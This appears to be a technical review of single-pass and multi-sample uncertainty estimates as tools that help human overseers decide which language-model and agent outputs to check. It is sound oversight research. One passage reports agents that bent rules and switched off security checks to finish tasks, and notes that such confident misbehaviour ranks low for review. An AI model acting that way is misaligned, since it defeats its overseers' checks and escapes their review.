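# Single-Pass and Multi-Sample Uncertainty Estimates for Overseeing Language Models and Agents

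## Uncertainty estimates and what an overseer uses them for

An uncertainty estimate for a language model is a score that indicates how unsure the model is about an output, or how likely the output is to be wrong. People who oversee an AI system can use these scores to decide which outputs to check. For example, a bank might use an AI agent, a language model that calls tools and chooses its own next steps, to open accounts for new clients. Suppose the agent completes 5,000 runs a day and staff can review 50 of them. If 4% of runs go wrong, there are 200 failures a day, and a random sample of 50 runs will contain two on average. If the scores ranked every failure above every successful run, all 50 reviewed runs would be failures, but the other 150 failures would still go unreviewed.

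The figures are invented, but agents already work at this scale. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* gives the example of a bank whose agents handle thousands of new clients a day, and notes that a person still has to review whatever an automatic monitor flags. Security analysts, who do similar work, face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories from its own coding agents, each trajectory being the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations in one run.

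Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI models, where there can be too much output to check. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires, so their output can be too hard to check.

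Most well-known oversight proposals address cases that are hard to judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) covers debate, in which a human judges the arguments of competing agents; recursive reward modelling, in which learned evaluators take over parts of the judging; and process reward models, which grade intermediate steps. The volume of output has had less attention, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large amounts of AI output such as code and experiments. Uncertainty estimates mainly help with volume. A reviewer can use them to decide where to look, but they don't make a hard case easier to judge.

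### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One computation through the network is a forward pass. During that pass each layer of the network holds a vector of numbers at each token, the hidden state, and the last layer's hidden state yields a score $z_i$ for every token that could come next. The model converts these scores into probabilities:

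$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The setting $T$ is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, they become 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at 2. A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs another forward pass for the next one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

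Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, write the whole process as $y = f(P(x,\theta))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $P$ the sequence of token probabilities and $f$ the decoding procedure. The formula helps show where different uncertainty estimates get their information.

A multi-sample estimate measures the disagreement among several outputs $y$ generated for the same input. The simplest version is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy, a more elaborate version, groups answers with the same meaning before measuring their spread.

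A single-pass estimate requires the model to generate an answer only once. Despite the name, this takes many forward passes, about 400 for a 400-token answer. The estimate can use the token probabilities $P$ or a probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from hidden states.

Self-assessment belongs with the single-pass estimates but takes slightly more compute than the others. The model can use a few extra tokens to state its confidence. In a variant called P(True), the model is given its own question and answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability it assigns to "True". In one set of experiments reported in *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), token probabilities required no computation beyond generating the answer, P(True) took one extra forward pass, and measuring agreement took eight further generations for each question.

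### Three things that "uncertainty" can mean

"Uncertainty" can refer to uncertainty about the world, variation in the model's own outputs, or the probability that a particular output is wrong. An overseer usually wants the probability of error, but the methods often measure output variation, which can differ from it.

A language model can give the same answer every time even when the outcome is uncertain. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin, five times with a plain prompt and five times with one that specified a fair coin. Both models answered "heads" every time. Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, is the usual measure of spread. It is 1 bit for a fair coin, but it was 0.0002 bits for GPT-4.1's answer to the plain prompt. Anyone who used that figure to measure uncertainty about the coin would wrongly think the outcome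 was nearly certain.

Outputs can also vary without any of them being wrong. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) includes the request "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model that knows both factions might name the Royalists in half its samples and the Parliamentarians in the other half, which gives one bit of entropy even though every answer is correct. The study compared 539 questions that had a single right answer with rewritten versions that accepted any of several. Averaged over five models, all 16 uncertainty methods were worse at identifying errors on the rewritten questions. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal, semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43. The model's stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26, so the problem also affects methods that don't resample.

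In *Why Don't You Know?*, ambiguous questions pushed the scores the other way, making them too low. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model could not answer without more context. A model can settle on one reading of such a question and answer it confidently when it should have asked what the user meant.

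*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty, which describes a model's whole distribution over possible answers, from confidence, which is the support the model gives to one answer. If the question is the capital of France, uncertainty is about how the model's probability is spread over Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and other answers, and confidence is the probability it gives to "Paris". Both describe the model. Neither is the probability that an output is wrong, because sampling answers from the model doesn't check whether they are true.

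This gap is clearest for consistent errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives in nearly every sample, so that sampling shows no disagreement. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition, taking the model's greedy answer, drawing 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and counting an error as consistent only if all 16 answers mean the same thing. Such errors are common. When Wang put questions about company filings to three models with eight or nine billion parameters, between 15% and 23% of the answers that all eight resamples confirmed were wrong.

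Larger models don't obviously fix this. Tan and colleagues compared models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, resampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. These models are small by late-2026 standards, though, and the trend may not hold for the largest ones.

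### Measuring how good a score is

Suppose an agent has completed ten runs, three of which failed. A method has given each run a risk score, presented as the probability of failure.

| Run | Risk score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | failure |
| 2 | 0.80 | success |
| 3 | 0.70 | failure |
| 4 | 0.60 | success |
| 5 | 0.50 | success |
| 6 | 0.40 | success |
| 7 | 0.30 | success |
| 8 | 0.20 | success |
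| 9 | 0.10 | failure |
| 10 | 0.05 | success |

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Three failures and seven successes make 21 pairs. Of the failures, run 1 ranks above all seven successes, run 3 above six of them, and run 9 above only run 10. The score therefore orders 14 of the 21 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67.

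Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The five riskiest runs have an average score of 0.70, but only two of the five failed, a rate of 0.40. The other five average 0.21 and one of them failed, a rate of 0.20. So the method exaggerates the risk at the top of the list and is about right at the bottom. The average gap between score and frequency is 0.155. (Ten runs are far too few to measure calibration in practice.)

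Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.67, but the average gap drops to about 0.07. Ranking and calibration are separate qualities, and which one the overseer needs depends on how it chooses what to check. The bank with fifty reviews a day only needs a good ranking, but a bank that wants to check every run with more than a 10% chance of failure needs accurate probabilities and enough staff to check however many runs exceed that threshold.

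If agreement between samples is badly calibrated, a rule that automatically accepts answers with high agreement can let through many errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. On the science questions, when at least 80% of the largest model's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

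Selective review means checking the outputs with the highest scores and accepting the rest. A reviewer with time for three of the ten runs reads runs 1, 2 and 3 and finds two of the three failures. Three runs chosen at random would contain 0.9 failures on average. The reviewer accepts the other seven runs unread. One of them, run 9, is a failure, so the error rate among accepted runs is 14%, compared with 30% without review. Run 9 is a consistent error, and a reviewer working down the list would have to read nine of the ten runs to find it.

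Two methods with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how useful they are to a reviewer. Another method might rank the three failures third, fourth and sixth. It would also order 14 of the 21 pairs correctly, but a reviewer with time for only two runs would find no failures with it and one with the original score. The bank's staff can review only the top 1% of their list, so the order of the other 99% doesn't affect what they find that day.

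Review guided by real scores catches moderately more errors than random review. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts data from clinical trials into tables and uses disagreement between two agents to choose which cells a person should check. The chosen cells made up 15.6% of the total and contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, whereas reviewing the same number of random cells would have raised it to 93.0%. On Wang's financial questions, reviewers who could check 20% of one model's answers would have caught 45% of its errors if a probe had chosen the answers, and 37% if P(True) had.

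### What the overseer decides

The simplest use of a score is to decide whether to accept finished work or send it to a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record, answers a question about the patient's care, and states its confidence. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. Reaching 76% reliability required human review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can therefore need quite different amounts of staff time, presumably because one better indicates which of its verdicts are wrong.

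An overseer can also use a score to stop a run or pause it to ask a question. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flight-booking agent that should ask before paying if it is unsure about the dates or the budget, since some bookings are costly to undo. Rules for interrupting a run are harder to test than rules for reviewing finished work. Chatrath and colleagues point out that researchers can test a review rule on saved records, but an interruption changes what follows, so testing an interruption rule requires running or simulating the agent again.

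The overseer can also use more computation by drawing extra samples or passing the task to another model. Ding found agreement more useful for deciding when to do this than as a measure of confidence, but a system that used agreement to decide when to call the largest model did worse than one that used the mid-sized model for everything.

The value of reviewing a case depends partly on the stakes and on whether the reviewer can help. Entropy measures neither, so the most uncertain case isn't always the best use of a reviewer's time. A 5% chance that an agent has deleted a customer database deserves attention before a 40% chance that it has written a clumsy email. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) proposes a score that predicts how a human reader would respond to a case and how much the response would improve the final decision.

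Finally, an agent can do something harmful without being uncertain about it. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a model's errors into bias (the same wrong outcome each time) and variance (outcomes that differ between samples). A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal has high bias and little variance, so its samples agree. In their experiments, variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned longer and took more actions. This is somewhat encouraging for methods that look for disagreement between samples, but those methods cannot detect errors that come from bias.

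Self-assessment has a similar gap if the agent is asked only whether the task will succeed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the main practical problem in OpenAI's monitoring was agents that tried too hard to finish a task and bent the rules to do it. An agent that switches off a security check to get its code running may be rightly confident that the code will run, which would put it near the bottom of the reviewers' list.

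## Estimating uncertainty from repeated samples

To measure how much a model's answers disagree, an overseer has to decide which of them count as different. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94, exactly what it would be if the second answer were "Rome". Merging the two Paris answers leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues called the entropy after merging semantic entropy. (These figures use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

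### Semantic entropy step by step

The method starts by drawing $K$ answers to the same prompt. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten at a temperature of 1. They also drew one at 0.1, which they treated as the model's real answer and marked right or wrong.

The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "She was born in May 1950" entails "She was born in 1950", but not the reverse, so they go in different groups. A second language model checks for entailment. Its input includes the question with each answer, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement. The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues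 checked a small entailment model against 300 hand-labelled answers. The model was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% of the time on questions about a passage.

The probability of a group $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers $s$ in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

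The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers get very small values. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean of the token probabilities and rescaled the group totals to add up to 1. They note that this length correction has little theoretical justification.

A discrete version replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with $n_c/K$, the share of the $K$ answers that fall in group $c$. It needs no token probabilities, so it works on models that return only text. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

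Suppose a model gives ten answers about when a company started. Six say 1998, three say 1989 and one says 2001. The discrete version gives

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Ten different answers would score $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, the maximum for ten samples. If all ten answers were 1989 and the right answer was 1998, they would form one group with probability 1 and the score would be zero, the same as for ten correct answers.

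Each question gets one score, so all ten answers share it. A reviewer who sees 0.90 knows that the model's answers vary, but not which of the three dates is wrong.

### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues published their tests in *Nature* in June 2024. They used six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Some of the questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The researchers left these passages out because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer.

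Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe on the final hidden state. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different set. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

The P(True) figure in this study comes from a multi-sample method. The prompt listed the model's other sampled answers before asking about the main one, so P(True) needed as much sampling as semantic entropy did. P(True) also improved with model size. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

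Paragraphs needed a different procedure. If GPT-4 rewrites a sentence of a biography, it may write about the person's family one time and their profession the next, which looks like disagreement but is only a change of subject. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split 21 biographies into 150 claims, write six questions that each claim would answer, and answer each question three more times. They then averaged the entropy over the six questions. This score identified the 45 false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it required 18 new answers per claim.

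### Other measures of agreement

Majority agreement is the share of samples in the largest group, 0.6 in the company example, and doesn't depend on how the other samples divide. If the four minority answers had all been different, majority agreement would still be 0.6, but semantic entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.23. The advantage of majority agreement is that people can read it as a probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* and ask whether answers with 70% agreement are right 70% of the time.

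*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence of a response by how well other sampled responses support it. The paper uses 20 extra samples, drawn at a temperature of 1, and tests five ways of measuring support. In one, a language model is prompted to classify whether a sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over the 20 samples. Another uses an entailment model to measure how strongly each sample contradicts the sentence.

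If the other samples don't mention an obscure but true detail, the first of these two versions will tend to count it as unsupported, while the second checks only for contradictions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by prompting the model about each claim directly, but it requires more generations.

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 biographical passages written by GPT-3. People labelled the 1,908 sentences and found 73% of them at least partly inaccurate, so flagging sentences at random would give a precision of 73%. Using GPT-3's token probabilities raised average precision to 83%, and SelfCheckGPT did considerably better without using token probabilities.

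Kernel language entropy replaces the groups with degrees of similarity. Strict grouping treats "apple" as no closer to "granny smith" than to "house", as Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out. Their method uses an entailment model to build a graph of how closely the answers are related, and converts the graph into a matrix $A$ of similarities, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. The score is the von Neumann entropy of the matrix, which is the ordinary entropy of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

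$$-\mathrm{Tr}(A \ln A) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy is 0.69 if the answers are unrelated ($s=0$), 0.33 if $s=0.8$, and zero if they mean the same thing ($s=1$). Semantic entropy is the special case where similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. In that case, the ten answers about the company give eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score is 0.90 again.

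Measuring similarity between samples on a finer scale seems to improve uncertainty estimates. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) tested twelve models that answer questions about images. With the same ten samples, kernel language entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.74 and semantic entropy 0.71. When Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on text models, the two best overall, Deg and EigV, also used graded similarities between samples.

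### What a few samples miss

If a model gives a different answer with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ further samples all agree with the first answer is $(1-p)^n$.

| Probability of a different answer | 5 samples all agree | 10 all agree | 20 all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 11% | 1% |

An alternative that the model gives one time in ten does not appear in five samples more often than not. It takes 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

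Small samples also make the entropy estimate too low on average. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the true entropy is 0.33, but the discrete estimate from five samples averages 0.22. No single estimate is close to the true value, because each is either zero (59% of cases) or at least 0.50.

A small sample can rank answers by uncertainty nearly as well as a larger one. Seifi and colleagues found that halving the samples from ten to five lowered the average AUROC of semantic entropy only from 0.71 to 0.68, probably because models often give several different answers to questions they get wrong. When Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers to each trivia question, the answers fell into 3.9 groups on average for questions the model got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right. Five samples are enough to detect that much disagreement. They are less adequate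 if an overseer plans to accept every answer on which the samples agree, because for many of those questions one more sample might have differed.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses a Bayesian estimator to get more information from each sample. The estimator starts with a prior over how the model's probability is divided among meanings, updates it with each sample, and reports the average entropy under the updated distribution. In a simplified case with two possible meanings, where every division of probability between them is equally likely under the prior, the estimate is 0.35 after five agreeing samples and 0.25 after ten. Calculating entropy directly from the sample frequencies gives zero both times.

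On its own, this correction gives the same score to every question whose ten samples agree, so it can't rank those questions. The estimator therefore also uses the probability of each sampled answer. For example, if the model gives one exact string a probability of 0.85, all other meanings together can have at most 0.15, compared with up to 0.95 if the string's probability is 0.05. The estimator therefore provides some information even after a single sample. It also has to guess how many meanings are possible, using a small separate set of questions.

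Ciosek and colleagues vary the number of samples by question. Their system keeps sampling until the variance of its entropy estimate falls below a chosen limit, so easy questions need fewer samples. On average, it reached the same AUROC as the original method with 59% as many samples.

Another approach is to search directly for answers with different meanings instead of relying on ordinary sampling to produce them. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, start from one answer and look for tokens whose replacement would change its meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" changes little, but replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" makes it a different claim. The method picks replacements that change the meaning and have fairly high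 probability under the model, then has the model finish the sentence. Because this finds unusual answers more often than ordinary sampling, each answer gets a weight of $p/q$, where $p$ is its probability under the model and $q$ its probability under the search. Aichberger and colleagues report better error detection than ordinary sampling on several question sets, with less computation.

### Temperature, grouping and the form of the question

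Agreement also depends on choices unrelated to whether an answer is right, such as the sampling temperature. Suppose one token decides between two answers, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. If we draw ten samples, all ten give the likelier answer 35% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.988 and 0.012, which raises this figure to 88%. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to 6%.

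Researchers have not agreed on the best sampling temperature. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5, because higher temperatures produced more varied but less accurate answers. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. Tan and colleagues counted consistent errors in samples drawn at 0.5, so some of those errors might not have been consistent at a higher temperature.

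The grouping model can separate answers that are compatible or merge answers that differ. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were "1 October 1998" and others were "1998". The method put them in different groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, though they were all compatible. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, grouped one set of answers in two ways. All ten samples fell into one group on 40% of questions when grouped by overlap in spelling, and on 79% when grouped by similarity between embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. A claim that a model "always gives the same answer" can therefore depend heavily on the grouping method.

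The form of the question also affects how much samples disagree. Questions with several right answers produce disagreement without error, as with the two factions in the English Civil War, while multiple-choice questions leave little room for disagreement. In the experiments by Seifi and colleagues, ten samples fell into 1.4 to 2.3 groups on multiple-choice questions and 5.2 to 5.6 on questions with free-form answers. A threshold chosen on one kind of question won't suit the other. It may not suit another model either, since Ou and colleagues found that larger models had lower uncertainty scores on every method they could compare.

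### How post-training narrows the range of answers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to be useful, a stage called post-training. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, and often direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, may follow. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find that post-training makes a model's samples more alike.

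Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through each stage of post-training. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The finished reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the finished chat model kept 34%. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. The wording of the outputs stayed at least as varied as before, so samples that look diverse at a glance could still be similar in meaning.

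The two models lost diversity at different stages. Fine-tuning alone removed 62% of the reasoning model's diversity, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to training examples that came from only two other models. The chat model, which learned from a broader mixture, lost 38% in fine-tuning and another 23% in DPO. Turning off the reasoning model's step-by-step reasoning made it less accurate but didn't restore its diversity.

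When a model makes fewer mistakes, its answers should agree more often, so less diversity isn't always bad for uncertainty estimation. On grade-school mathematics, the reasoning model got 93% of its single attempts right and the base model 56%, so some of the lost diversity was wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring diversity among correct outputs only. 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a programming test. They didn't measure whether agreement became a worse guide to error.

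Liu addresses that question more directly by testing small models on questions that invite common misconceptions. The base version of Qwen3-14B gave ten samples that all fell into one group on 1.0% of 200 such questions, and the post-trained version did so on 28.5%. Semantic entropy is zero in those cases, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Raising the temperature helped only partly. In a smaller test with five samples per question, all five agreed on 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 38% at 1.5.

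But the effect varies widely between models. The same measure was 5.5% for a post-trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 1.0% for a Mistral model and 0.5% for Tulu 3. In another Mistral-based model, most of the increase came from DPO, whereas Karouzos and colleagues found the largest losses in fine-tuning. The effect seems to depend on the particular training recipe. Developers of the largest models seldom release the intermediate versions that outsiders would need to test their recipes.

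Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration in models of up to 72 billion parameters, with 50 samples per question. When base models answered directly, the share of samples that gave the most common answer was close to the rate at which that answer was correct. The researchers attribute this to how base models learn. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that answer would improve the model's predictions of the training text, so training should already have made the change. This explanation holds only if the model can in effect predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing.

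Post-training with preferences or rewards optimizes a different objective, so the argument no longer applies. In one family of Mistral models, the base and fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was much worse. Post-trained models were mostly overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, because the model can't predict its answer before working it out, but it made base models underconfident. On grade-school mathematics, the most common answer was nearly always right even when only a small majority of samples agreed on it, so an overseer who relied on the agreement rate would send many correct answers for review.

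### Why disagreement should indicate error

Disagreement among sampled answers shows that some are wrong if answers in different groups make different claims and the question has only one correct answer. At most one group can then be correct, so if ten answers split into groups of six, three and one, at least four must be wrong, whatever the model was trained on. The BSkyB dates violate the first condition, and the Civil War factions violate the second.

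An overseer who leaves some answers unread is inferring correctness from agreement between samples, which requires two further assumptions. First, the overseer must draw enough samples, at a high enough temperature, to reveal any alternatives to which the model gives substantial probability. Second, when the model doesn't have the right answer, it must spread its probability over several wrong ones. Manakul and colleagues defend the second assumption with an example. A model trained on a lot of text about Lionel Messi will complete "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer" almost every time, but it has little information for completing "John Smith is a", so many professions are about equally likely.

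Consistent errors break the premise that wrong answers are spread out. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy will be zero even when the other three premises hold, with perfect grouping and unlimited samples. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors learned from false training data, systematic reasoning failures, and falsehoods that training has rewarded. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method "won't catch" consistent mistakes.

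How much this matters depends on how many errors are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues argued that confabulations must be a large share of errors, because a probe did worse than semantic entropy even though it can in principle detect other errors too. This is weak evidence because their probe was a simple classifier trained on 400 questions from each set, and a better one might have found more. Direct counts of errors among unanimous answers, such as Wang's, are more informative.

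Measuring calibration can test the premise for a particular model. If majority agreement is well calibrated, answers that appear in nearly every sample are nearly always right, so consistent errors must be rare. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in base models that answered directly, but overseers mostly deal with post-trained models that reason before they answer.

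## Estimating uncertainty from a single run

A single-pass estimate avoids generating the answer again, but it can require more access to the model. Anyone who can send a prompt can ask a model how confident it is. Token probabilities are available only if the provider returns them, and only the developer or someone running an open model can read hidden states.

### Token probabilities

The most direct score is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, define the sequence probability and its negative log-likelihood (NLL) as

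$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x), \qquad \mathrm{NLL}(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A high NLL means an improbable answer. The length-normalised form, $\mathrm{NLL}/T$, reduces the penalty on long answers by averaging over the tokens, and $\exp(-\mathrm{NLL}/T)$ is the geometric mean of their probabilities.

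Token entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model could have chosen but didn't. At position $t$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<t}, x) \ln p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $v$ runs over every possible next token. The score for an answer is usually the average over its positions.

These scores all mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. Suppose a model answers "Who wrote Hamlet?" with "Penned by Shakespeare", and the three words, counted as one token each, have probabilities of 0.02, 0.98 and 0.97. The sequence probability is 0.019 and the length-normalised probability is 0.27. The same model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Sydney", which has a probability of 0.60. Both scores rank the correct answer as riskier than the wrong one because "penned" is an unusual way to begin, even though the model gave "Shakespeare" a probability of 0.97.

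Token entropy can be misleading in the same way. If a model is equally likely to begin with "Written", "Penned" or "Composed", the entropy at that position is 1.10 nats, although all three lead to the same claim. If the model gives Sydney a 60% probability and Canberra 40%, the entropy is only 0.67 nats.

Normalising for length can also hide an error. If every token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.97, the geometric mean is 0.97. If one of those tokens is instead a wrong date with a probability of 0.10, the mean only falls to 0.95. Nguyen and colleagues tested short answers to trivia and science questions, and the plain NLL ranked errors better than the normalised form in eight of ten combinations of model and question set.

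The plain NLL of one answer also beat semantic entropy from ten samples in all ten combinations. But the samples came from diverse beam search, which is designed to make them differ, and this may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage.

Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid the wording problem. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out that a model's probability for one answer can be split between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". When they labelled the options with letters, each option became a single token, and their largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated.

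### Asking the model

P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true, extends this approach to open-ended questions. Unusual wording affects P(True) less because the model chooses between fixed labels.

P(True) needs an interface that returns token probabilities and a model that can judge its own work. Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code, and found that larger models were better at judging their own answers. Models also tended to rate their own samples as plausible. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them, though the examples did little to improve AUROC.

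Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "80%" or "very likely". It works through any interface that returns text. For many widely used models it is the only signal other than resampling, because providers don't release token probabilities.

A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated without helping a reviewer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. If it is right 70% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence. Some real models state nearly constant confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one set.

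Kumaran's main experiment tested whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. Models answered a multiple-choice question and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning, the AUROC for predicting correctness was between 0.51 and 0.68 for stated confidence, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the token probabilities of the option letters. Stated confidence usually predicted the later decision much better than it predicted correctness. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for verbal ratings and 0.20 for numerical ratings, but only 0.02 for token probabilities.

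A model that withholds its doubtful answers would produce some gap even if its stated confidence measured only correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision but predicted correctness hardly better than chance. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern. Stated confidence seems to indicate mainly whether a model will stand by its answer. This is a weakness for an overseer, who most needs warning about wrong answers that the model would stand by.

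Other comparisons of stated confidence and token probabilities have had mixed results. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also reports that stated confidence was worse, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated and another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions. It also shows that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even for the same answers.

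### How to train a probe

Training a probe starts with a set of questions that have known answers. The model answers each one, and the researcher saves its hidden states and labels the answer right or wrong. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three automatic labelling methods in *From Signals to Transfer* and got the best probes when a language model judged the answers. Labels based on word overlap with a reference answer often made the probe worse.

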